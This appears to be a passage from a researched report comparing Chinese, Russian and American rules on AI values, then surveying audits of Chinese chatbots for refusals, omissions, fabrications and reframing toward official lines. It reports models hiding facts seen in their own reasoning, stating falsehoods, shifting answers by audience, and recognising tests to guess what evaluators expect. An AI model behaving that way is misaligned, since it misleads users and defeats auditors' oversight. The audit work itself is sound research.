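Putin's premise has some support, since a cross-national audit of 37 countries has linked the way models describe a government to that government's control of the media. But his remedy puts a government in charge of the correction, and the Kremlin has a large stake in how models present patriotism and historical memory. An analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the values requirement to a military doctrine that treats collective identity as a security battlefield, and the doctrine to the Moscow protests of 2011–12. Articles in a military journal are only indirect evidence of what lawmakers intended, though Rapoport's remark supports the same interpretation.

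Opponents of the bill won some changes. Businesses complained that it would raise costs and deprive Russians of advanced technology, and a presidential council on civil law found that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code. The government cut the text from 21 articles to 13. The new version kept the values requirement but dropped the requirement to train only on Russian data, and it contained no power to ban foreign models.

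Some of these concessions were probably unavoidable. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models. Denuo mentions that Russian businesses build on DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A chatbot certified for Russian values could therefore also contain tuning that a Chinese company did for Beijing.

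Russian journalists can still make fun of the test. The regional outlet Pskovskaya Lenta Novostey published a column, *Нейросеть, вы духовная? А историческую память уважаете?* (2026), about how many points a neural network would get for patriotism. But Meduza and TV Rain, which have covered the policy more critically, work from exile because the authorities have outlawed them as "undesirable organisations". A developer whose model failed could try to sue, but it would have to convince a Russian court that a state institute was wrong about Russian values.

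The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) argues that the law puts domestic models under state control and that Russia now wants to export the same arrangement.

### The American order on "woke" AI

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, permits federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

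The order's opening section calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies affecting AI, although the principles themselves sound procedural. DEI refers to policies and ideas about fair treatment that many of Trump's opponents support. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A vendor could reasonably conclude that officials would look harder for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias. Brookings questions what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice, since presumably it cannot mean that algorithms must favour discrimination.

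The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the guidance that puts the order into practice, requires agencies to collect four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, technical documentation of the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report bad answers. It does not mention DEI, list approved answers, or set a pass mark.

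An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, hidden instructions, filters and bias tests. One suggested test uses matched pairs of prompts on political topics. An agency might request a speech for a tax rise and another against it, then check whether the model wrote both with equal care. The agency would not need an official position on taxes to judge the results, but it would still have to use judgment in deciding which topics are political and what counts as equal treatment.

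Agencies can also ask whether a developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. A company offering a service based on a Chinese model might then have to disclose the model's state-directed tuning. This requirement does not in itself exclude the model, whereas some governments have banned their own staff from using Chinese models.

The order applies only to federal procurement and says, in a passage quoted by Axios, that the government should be wary of regulating how commercial models work. A chatbot that fails the neutrality principle remains legal for anyone outside the federal government to use. National security systems are exempt, although the guidance encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The guidance also excludes AI that contractors use for their own administrative work.

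The rules could still affect the public, because a developer might adjust its main model to keep its federal contracts. Lawfare cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that federal agencies are deploying more and more language models, so these contracts are becoming more valuable. But the guidance treats customisable instructions for a particular client as relevant evidence of compliance, so a company could spend less by giving agencies their own settings and leaving its public chatbot unchanged.

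The guidance is in force. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for including the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. The most severe penalty is contract termination, which the guidance reserves for vendors that refuse to correct an identified problem. A vendor can challenge a termination before a contract appeals board or a federal court, and might also raise constitutional objections to the order. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and a later president could revoke the order sooner.

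A company may still comply quietly if it decides that a dispute with its largest customer is not worth the trouble, and then no court will examine the rule. But American newspapers and research institutes can criticise the policy openly, and nothing in the order protects the president or the government from unflattering answers.

### How the three governments compare

| | China | Russia | United States |
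|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | The state in the political clauses, the public in others | Mainly an identity that the state defines | Users who need accurate answers, but also one side in a domestic dispute |
| What it binds | Generative AI services offered to the public | Models whose developers seek official status | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| What it prescribes | Mostly limits on viewpoint | Viewpoint, judged with reference data | Mostly procedure, with one ideology singled out |
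| Main sanction | Suspension of the service, possible prosecution | No status, and exclusion from reserved uses | Loss of the contract |
| Room to contest it | Very little in public | Some lobbying and satire, little independent review | Courts, press and elections |

Under Russia's law, a model must follow values set by the state to be certified. For now, this requirement applies only to developers that seek certification. Whether certification remains optional in practice will depend largely on which uses the government reserves for certified models.

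The American order is harder to classify. It meets part of the definition because it binds vendors and lets the government decide what neutrality requires. But a model that followed the guidance literally would have no official position to defend. The order is better described as a procurement rule with a partisan purpose than as a mandate, unless agencies begin to reject models for giving accurate answers that the administration dislikes.

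### Rules that companies set themselves

Others besides governments also steer chatbots towards political positions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to the false claim that there is a campaign to exterminate white South Africans. xAI acknowledged that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this broke its policies and promised to publish the instructions, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

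Like a viewpoint rule, the instruction favoured a particular political message, but no state was behind it. Users noticed within hours, partly because the change was so clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa, in measured language, could have lasted much longer. Journalists reported the incident, and anyone who disliked Grok's answers could open another chatbot, but no outside authority checked xAI's account of what had happened.

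OpenAI takes a more orderly approach with its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first takes priority, but only within boundaries that OpenAI sets. Nobody elected OpenAI to choose these values, and hundreds of millions of people use a product that it trains to follow them. Publication lets outsiders compare an answer with the stated rule and complain about any difference, though it doesn't prove that the model follows the rule.

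### The objection that everyone imposes values

Some people would reject the whole distinction and say that "official-values mandate" is just a name for values one dislikes. Every developer has to choose training text, tell human raters which replies are better and decide what the model should refuse, and there is no neutral way to make those choices. Putin and Trump both use a version of this argument when they present their own policies as a defence against values that somebody else has already put into AI models.

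OpenAI and the US government also set values for AI models, but China's rules apply more widely and carry heavier penalties. A company's rule covers its own products, whereas China's rules cover every provider that serves the public, so a Chinese user who switches to another domestic chatbot meets the same prohibitions. A developer that rejects OpenAI's values can build a competing model, and one that rejects Washington's loses the government as a customer, but a Chinese provider that rejects Beijing's can lose the right to operate. People can also contest a rule much more easily where they can read it, publish evidence against it and challenge it in an independent court.

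These are differences of degree, and they can shrink. If two or three companies supplied nearly all the chatbots in a country, their private rules would apply almost as widely as a law, but without the elections and courts that can correct a law. Governments can also pressure companies without written rules. Batke and Edelson's test for a state restriction is a government request backed by real consequences. If an American developer retuned its public chatbot to protect its federal contracts, the change would come close to meeting that test, even though the order does not cover that chatbot.

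## Refusal, omission and falsehood in audits of censored models

China's rules leave each company to work out what its model may say. Researchers can examine the result with an audit, a systematic test that uses prepared questions and stated rules for scoring the model's answers. Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton carried out one of the most detailed audits. They asked Chinese and American models the same political questions, and published the questions and data.

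### 145 questions for nine models

Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions in Chinese in June 2023 and translated them into English. Each asks for information about a person, event, law or organisation. The topics come from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before blocking the whole Chinese edition in 2015. The topics range from the man who stood in front of the tanks in 1989 to a Chinese boycott of *Kung Fu Panda 2*.

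Thirty of the questions are less sensitive, because the government allows people to discuss their topics or publicises its own account of them. Pan and Xu chose these questions by judgment, then checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about the topics, which include Xi Jinping, the Charity Law, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and, surprisingly, the Great Chinese Famine.

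Four of the nine models were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The American models were Llama 2, a modified "uncensored" version of it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2025.

Pan and Xu asked each model every question once in each of 100 conversations, in a new random order, although Ernie Bot had fewer than 100 conversations at some settings. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a single attempt could mislead. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, but this hardly changed the refusal rates.

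The researchers measured refusals, reply length in characters, and complete inaccuracy. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was no longer than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human judges more than 90% of the time. They called a reply completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer, even if it contained no false statements. A correct reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her.

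### What the models did in Chinese

| Model | Origin | Refusals | Average length in characters | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 172 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 265 | 23% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 180 | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 422 | 9% |
| Llama 2 uncensored | US | 2.8% | 319 | Not scored |
| GPT-4 | US | 2.4% | 377 | 10% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1.3% | 315 | Not scored |
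| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 513 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | 965 | 8% |

These figures, calculated from the supplement to Pan and Xu, are for questions in Chinese. For models run at several temperatures, the table uses results from the lowest temperature. DeepSeek's inaccuracy was slightly lower at the other temperature, and the article rounds it to about 22%.

Refusals show the clearest difference between the Chinese and American models. Even ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, did so more than three times as often as any American one. BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, and then protests and associations. The order was similar for the other Chinese models. They rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies or about tragic events in history, on which the government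 has its own account.

The evidence on length is weaker. Refusals are short, so they bring down a model's average. Even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals, Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, but GPT-4o's very long answers account for much of that gap. ChatGLM averaged 447 characters without refusals, more than GPT-4's 382. Comparing each model with itself is more revealing. Without refusals, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 400 characters across all questions and about 590 on the 30 less sensitive ones. GPT-4o also wrote more about the less sensitive topics, but only by about an eighth.

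Only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek were clearly less accurate than the American models. The inaccuracy rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were not significantly higher than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-4's rate was higher than both. But a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to give a wrong answer. If the percentages are shares of all questions, as the supplement's calculations suggest, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate.

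Pan and Xu found three patterns among these answers: refutation, which disputes the question (as with Wei Jingsheng); avoidance, which omits information (as with the Great Firewall); and fabrication, which states falsehoods (as with Liu Xiaobo). They do not report how common each pattern was, so DeepSeek's 22% can't be read as the share of its answers that were lies.

### Could something other than censorship explain the gap?

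Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Chinese developers may have trained their models on different text, which reflects local social conventions as well as past censorship, but this result suggests that training text alone does not explain the refusals. If it did, the same model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu could not make this comparison for Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

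The language test is useful but imperfect, because developers in China also choose which English text to train on, and a model can carry what it learned in one language into another. The refusal measure's list of phrases includes "I do not know", so an honest admission of ignorance caused by missing training text could count as a refusal.

Market demand might also explain the difference, if Chinese companies trained their models for customers who want different things from a chatbot. Or Chinese developers might have produced weaker models because they had less money, computing power and expertise. In either case, the models should also have done badly on the 30 less sensitive questions. Instead, the Chinese models refused these much less often than the full set, and the gap with the American models narrowed considerably. The answers were also similar in length, except for GPT-4o's.

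This comparison makes a general weakness unlikely as the main cause, but the two groups of questions differ in more than sensitivity. The less sensitive group includes Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, while the rest includes Qian Yunhui, a village leader from Zhejiang whose death attracted attention online. A weak model might be able to answer questions about Mao but not Qian. Obscurity can't explain refusals about the 1989 protests, though, which are very well known outside China. The 30 questions also don't rule out market demand for caution on politics in particular. A Chinese business might prefer a chatbot that avoids dissidents because the business could get into trouble, in which case the demand would result from government pressure.

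ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The Chinese models released afterwards refused far more, while refusal rates among the American models barely changed. This timing is also consistent with the Measures having increased refusals, but ChatGLM came out of academic research, which might explain its lower refusal rate, and one early model is not enough to establish a trend.

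Pan and Xu's study is observational, and they do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals. They could not train the same model both with and without the Chinese mandate. They also used fixed wording, and a question about "the pro-democracy activist Ai Weiwei" might get a different response from one about the artist Ai Weiwei. State-directed tuning or filtering probably accounts for much of the gap in refusals, and differences in training text for some of it.

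The exact rates are also out of date. Three of the Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025, before the national standard and its limit on refusals took effect. Some newer Chinese models rarely refuse, and *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) scores refusal separately from official framing because a model can stop refusing but still use that framing. Counting refusals also misses many evasive replies. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models often deflected Chinese-language political requests by sending the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help.

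### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

An auditor who sees only a model's final answer can't tell what the model left out of it. DeepSeek's R1 also shows its reasoning, so the two can be compared. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, did this for 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They also gave it 20 topics meant to be harmless, such as the blocked Suez Canal and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

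Only 12 of the 646 topics produced neither reasoning nor an answer. For four of these, DeepSeek's system returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned a blank response. On another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned at least one keyword from the question but the answer mentioned none. This happened most often with topics about the legal system, politics and history, and never with the harmless topics or those about technology and the environment.

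Qiu and colleagues found 12 outright failures, just under 2% of their topics, while Pan and Xu measured a 36% refusal rate for DeepSeek, but the two studies counted different things. If R1 reasoned about a topic and then gave a canned apology, Qiu and colleagues' definitions would place the topic among the 72, not the 12. Many of their topics also concerned the economy, education and public health, whereas Pan and Xu asked mostly about dissidents, protests, religion and disputed territory.

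The 72 cases are good evidence that something changed between the reasoning and the answer, but weaker evidence that R1 had the facts and left them out, because a model can repeat a dissident's name from the question without having any other information about the person. The keyword test can also miss a topic that the answer discusses in different words.

Qiu and colleagues tried to find out what was missing from R1's answers by giving its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treating V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "data" and "government" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. On broad social topics, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and Qiu and colleagues consider them possible traces of propaganda.

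This second comparison is hard to interpret because the missing words also include "objective" and "dimension", which sound like a model's notes for planning a balanced reply. V3 was given those notes and may have echoed them, while R1's answer to the user didn't need to repeat them. "Innovation" is also common in business writing that has little to do with the party. V3 comes from the same company and may share some of R1's tuning, which would hide part of any suppression. The word counts are a reason to read the answers closely, but they can't establish that a particular fact is missing.

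### Blocking by the service

Both of these audits sent questions through a programming interface, which lets software communicate with a model directly. Most people use a website or an app, where the company can add more filters. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. In March 2025, their software typed 80 questions into each site as a person would, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated every test five times. It also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server, so they could compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

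Counting each language version separately gives 240 questions. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of them at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Doubao's low figure does not show that it was more open, because a service has less need for filters if its model already avoids forbidden answers.

The services could block a question before processing it, after searching the web, or while sending the answer. Blocks on the question itself were very consistent. Four of the five services rejected "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" every time in both forms of Chinese. They also rejected a question about "May 35th", a way of writing 4 June to get past censors.

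Blocks on answers were much less predictable. Of the 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 were blocked in all five attempts. The filter reacts to the words in the answer, which vary between attempts, so even a harmless question can trigger it. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a complete and unremarkable answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page then replaced it with a content security warning.

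On DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, users could sometimes briefly see part of an answer before the site withdrew it. The withdrawn answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average almost as long as complete ones, so the model had nearly finished. This is stronger evidence of censorship than a difference in refusal rates, because neither ignorance nor weak technology can explain the removal of an answer that the model has already written. The error codes from DeepSeek and Kimi also referred to a content filter.

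Baidu-Chat's filter could also create omissions by hiding part of an answer. In an example from the slides of Ablove and colleagues, the server sent a full reply about the Cultural Revolution, but the page displayed only the opening. A user would have read that Mao's movement took China from traditional to modern culture and from farming to industry, but not that it served to consolidate his power or that the party became more authoritarian. Even the full reply was rather generous to Mao, and the cut removed most of what could count as criticism.

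Web search created another risk for the companies because it could bring in foreign reporting. Excluding questions it rejected at the start, DeepSeek answered 88% of the time when it did not search and 22% when it did. The search may not have caused all of this difference, since DeepSeek may have been more likely to search on sensitive subjects. In some cases the browser had received links to Wikipedia or the BBC before the site blocked the answer.

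These tests were run from the United States, and smaller ones in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found the same types of blocking. The filters therefore affect users whom Chinese law does not require the companies to censor. The websites change often, but answers are still being withdrawn. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test on 17 November 2026 in which nine models, four of them Chinese, were asked about feminism in China. In two cases, text appeared on the screen and then vanished.

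### What users of the chatbots see

In 2025, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested the consumer versions of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen. Its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, covers more than 100 prompts, mostly in Chinese, on about 30 topics, sent from accounts set to New York. When asked for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, DeepSeek named several scientists, but the whole list vanished once it reached the letters "Liu", the start of Liu Xiaobo's name. A comparison of the leadership styles of Xi, Trump and Putin disappeared in the same way.

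The chatbots also left out facts without any visible sign. Testers twice asked DeepSeek why Zhang Zhan, a journalist who had reported on the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, was in prison. Both replies praised China's independent judiciary and warned about disinformation, and neither named Zhang. The wording was almost identical, which suggested to the testers that the chatbot was following a script, though heavy training on approved replies could also produce such similar wording.

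Testers of consumer chatbots can also ask about events too recent for a fixed list of questions from 2023. In July 2025, hundreds of Chinese children had lead poisoning from food contaminated with industrial pigments. At the height of the scandal, DeepSeek told the testers that the government put people's lives and health first and was already investigating. Its answers to further questions about who was responsible were equally vague, so a parent would have learned that something had happened but not who was to blame.

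DeepSeek refused most often of the three, and fairly plainly. Ernie and Qwen wrote longer replies that were sometimes completely misleading. Ranking the models by refusals alone would make DeepSeek look like the worst source of information, although a user may be better off with a refusal than with a detailed falsehood. Questions in English, French and Japanese led to nearly the same refusals and official positions. Pan and Xu had found somewhat fewer refusals in English, but they agree that language matters less than where the model comes from.

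These results are best treated as examples, because Reporters Without Borders gives no scoring rules or rates and did not put the same questions to foreign chatbots. It also has a stake in the subject, and one of its prompts concerned its own press freedom index, which ranked China 178th of 180 countries. Ernie replied that the organisation was a "Western political instrument disguised as a defender of press freedom."

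### Telling censorship from an innocent mistake

A refusal is fairly easy to recognise from its wording, even when its cause is unclear. To classify a false answer, an auditor needs to know the truth and why the model got it wrong. Accuracy is also harder to score reliably than refusal. Pan and Xu's accuracy scores agreed with human judges 83% of the time, compared with more than 90% for refusals.

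American models give a rough baseline for errors without Chinese censorship. They gave completely inaccurate answers to between 6% and 10% of Pan and Xu's questions, presumably because some of the people and events are obscure. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, so something else must explain the additional 12 to 16 percentage points. This calculation assumes that an uncensored DeepSeek would have made about as many errors unrelated to censorship as the American models did, which nobody has tested.

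Censorship can cause errors that the developer did not intend. If the state has removed nearly every account of a protest from the Chinese internet, a model trained on what remains may invent the details. An auditor who sees only the answer can't tell whether the error came from censorship or from an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge.

The answer about Liu Xiaobo shows how ambiguous a falsehood can be. Pan and Xu described Liu in their question as a Nobel Peace Prize winner, and the model still called him a Japanese scientist. The answer hides who he was, but it doesn't repeat any official position, and a company that wanted to keep him out of its chatbot could have used a refusal. The model may have invented the answer because its training text contained so little about him.

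Repeating a question can help rule out a lack of information as the cause of a false answer. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times, in simplified Chinese, why Qin Gang had lost his post as China's foreign minister. In one answer, Qwen replied that "Comrade Qin Gang" had not been dismissed and that his departure was a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it mentioned his dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair. Qwen clearly had access to that account, and its false answer used the party's language for personnel matters. Tuning is a much better explanation than a lack of information, although the testers had web search switched on, so some of the variation could have come from search results.

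The same inconsistency appears in a model run outside a company's website. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) collected 90 sensitive questions that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B answered sometimes correctly and sometimes falsely, and used them to test methods for finding hidden knowledge. The selection favoured questions that produced many falsehoods, so the results do not show how often the model generally answers falsely.

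Repeating a question helps less when a model gives the same false answer every time, because either ignorance or thorough tuning can cause this. An auditor could then ask about equally obscure people who have no political importance. If the model makes just as many mistakes about them, censorship is a less likely explanation. Recording mistakes separately from political framing also helps. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, which tests models on images, does this so that a model does not count as censored for getting the colour of a chair wrong.

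Another approach is to start with falsehoods that favour the government. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims promoted by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). Ten claims are a small sample, and a chatbot can fail to debunk a claim without repeating it. The test does reduce the risk of mistaking random errors for bias, since an invented detail is unlikely to match a state media story by chance. But a chatbot that repeats such a story may have inherited the slant from its training data rather than from state-directed tuning.

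## Answers that carry the official line

Reframing, in which a model gives the official position as its answer, is harder to count than refusals or factual errors. An auditor can find refusals by their wording and check a false date against the record. A reframed reply is fluent and on topic, and every statement in it may be true, so the auditor has to judge whether it favours the government.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, by Guang Yang and colleagues, gives a workable definition of reframing. The researchers first listed the facts that a faithful answer on each subject had to convey. They counted an answer as reframing only if it advanced the government's narrative relative to those facts. Agreeing with an official position was not enough to qualify, but an answer that promoted the official account still counted if it included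 a few accurate facts.

Yang and colleagues divide reframing into endorsement, substitution and deflection. Endorsement openly praises or defends the state. For example, a Chinese chatbot told testers from Reporters Without Borders that the problems they raised could be solved "under the leadership of the Party and the government". Substitution replaces a sensitive subject with a harmless one, for instance by calling a detention camp a training centre. Deflection points to other countries' faults or creates a false balance between two accounts.

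Reframing and omission often occur together, but a reply can do one without the other. For example, a reply that mentions the killings of 1989 but presents them as necessary for stability reframes the event without omitting the deaths.

Reframing is harder to distinguish from ordinary opinion. Many people think order matters more than elections, and it is legitimate for a model to explain their view on request. It is reframing if the user asked for facts and the model presents that view as settled. Asking the model about other governments also helps, because being too favorable to all of them is a different problem from being too favorable only to Beijing.

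### Current models

The broadest recent test is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), from Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. It put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. Some questions were about facts, and others were about opinions or value judgments. The test had five language versions, and the models answered in their own words.

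Ozerov defines a "pro-China lean" as agreeing with official positions and narratives, describing the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or siding with government authority on a question of values. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and a mixed answer counts as zero. Readers can choose whether to count a refusal as zero, count it as +1 or exclude it.

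How refusals are scored can change the result. Suppose a model criticises Beijing in four answers, supports it in two and refuses to answer four other questions. If criticism scores −1 and support +1, the model averages −0.2 when refusals count as 0, +0.2 when they count as +1, and −0.33 when they are excluded. The scoring matters most for DeepSeek's latest model, which still refuses many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. This is consistent with the effect of a national standard that limits refusals, although Ozerov did not test whether the standard caused it.

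A model's country of origin only roughly predicts how pro-China its answers are. Ozerov's main chart, which appears to run from most to least pro-China, begins with six Chinese models, led by DeepSeek's older R1. But South Korea's Solar Pro 4 comes next, ahead of four other Chinese models, and China's MiMo V2.6 Pro is below Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes" and referred to extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the party's narratives.

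An answer as blunt as GLM's would be risky for a company to give the Chinese public. But GLM was asked in English, and most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, than in English, Russian or Spanish. American models showed this too, but the differences were much larger in Chinese models. Answers in Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, were slightly less favourable than those in Simplified. An audit in English alone is therefore likely to understate how far a model supports the Chinese government when it answers people in mainland China.

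Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question to infer what kind of answer the user expects. To test this, he added a hidden instruction telling the model that it worked inside a company in a particular country. Telling models that they were in the United States generally reduced their lean, and some gave answers more favourable to China when told that the company was in mainland China. These models can evidently give different accounts of the same subject, depending partly on the audience.

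The lean also typically fell when Ozerov ran Chinese models in a harness, software that lets a model act as an agent, such as by writing and running code. Refusals and endorsements fell too. A harness puts technical instructions before the question, which may take the model outside the situations its political tuning covered. This explanation is a guess, but the result means a company can't judge the model in its coding tool by testing it in a chat window.

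Forcing models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially. It made them much more likely to recognise that they were being tested and to reason about which answer the tester expected. Multiple-choice audits are easy to score, but this effect makes them a poor substitute for reading what a model writes. Ozerov also found that some "decision models", which return quick structured judgments for sorting and classifying material, assigned high probabilities to certain pro-China positions. Software might use such a judgment to label a news article without anybody reading an explanation.

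### Photographs

Yang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They showed the models 200 pictures on subjects such as Tibet, Hong Kong and party leaders, and asked for a description in both Chinese and English. For 52 of the subjects, they also named the person or event in text alone. These tests, together with others on altered images, produced 21,708 answers. Two AI systems from American companies scored all the answers, and three human experts checked a sample of 200.

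One answer described tanks on Chang'an Avenue, the road past Tiananmen Square, as a "military parade" that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center", and a third called the flag of the Republic of China, Taiwan's formal name, a flag of "Taiwan Province". About three quarters of the reframed answers made substitutions like these, about half openly endorsed the official line, and 15% deflected. An answer could do more than one of these. A search for refusal phrases caught fewer than 5% of the reframed answers.

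Chinese models reframed 12.9% of the time, and the two non-Chinese models 4%. On 45 less sensitive pictures, such as the standard portrait of Mao, the rates fell to 3.5% and 0.4%. The gap was concentrated on subjects the state censors, as in Pan and Xu's audit. Its size is uncertain. The second AI judge's ratings implied that Chinese models reframed 1.6 times as often as the others, half the first judge's estimate. With only two non-Chinese models, the difference was not statistically significant when whole models were the unit of comparison.

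Models reframed 36.5% of answers and refused another 25% when the researchers named a subject in text, but reframed only 9.8% when given a picture of the same subject. A description of a picture may cover only clothes and buildings, while a request to introduce the Hong Kong activist Agnes Chow immediately raises her politics. But even a plain black silhouette of the 1989 hunger strike led to reframing in 9 of 54 attempts, whereas silhouettes of a cat and a child led to none.

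All nine models are small, so the percentages do not describe the largest commercial chatbots. The percentages are probably too low even for these models, because each AI judge missed more than half of the reframed answers that most of the human experts identified. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models, reframing rose as refusals fell.

### Questions about other countries

Tuning meant for questions about China can also affect answers about other places. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Central European Institute of Asian Studies asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, on topics ranging from food to surveillance. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 produced a sentence about Australia followed by the claim that China "consistently upholds peaceful development"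 under the Communist Party's leadership.

In about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, Kimi repeated party messaging instead of discussing the country in the question. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. The topic triggered the messaging, and it mattered little whether the country was friendly or hostile to China. The same four phrases therefore kept recurring, including "win-win cooperation" and "non-interference in internal affairs". Answers about cuisine and geography were normal, except those about Taiwan.

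A report by Estonia's foreign intelligence service inspired the experiment. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views*, the service found that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers" on security matters.

CEIAS and Yang and colleagues both found that language makes a large difference for most models, though they counted different things.

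| Test | Models | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: reframed answers | Seven Chinese models | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Yang and colleagues: reframed answers | Two other models | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| CEIAS: China displaces the country asked about, ten most affected topics | Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| Same | DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Same | GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Same | Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

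CEIAS asked each question once per language and used Claude to score the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes questions to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. It tested no American or European models for comparison. Even so, a human reader can easily verify the basic finding, because an answer about Australia that spends most of its length on China has plainly gone wrong. Such an answer is clumsy propaganda, since a user who wanted to know about Australia will notice the change of subject but might not notice the bias in a tactful reply about China.

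### Taiwan

Taiwan has its own elected government, currency and army, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. All four models in the CEIAS test had trouble answering questions about Taiwan on almost any subject. China's position displaced the answer in 81% of the 160 replies, with rates ranging from 50% for GLM-5 to 97.5% for Qwen. When asked about the national cuisine, Qwen began, "It is important to clarify that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", before discussing the food.

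In February 2026, Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested 17 models for his benchmark paper, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*. He asked each model ten questions in Traditional Chinese and English, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "What is the capital of Taiwan?" An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, wasn't evasive, and contained no forbidden phrases, such as "sacred territory". GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini scored ten out of ten in both languages, while Qwen3 Max scored zero in both.

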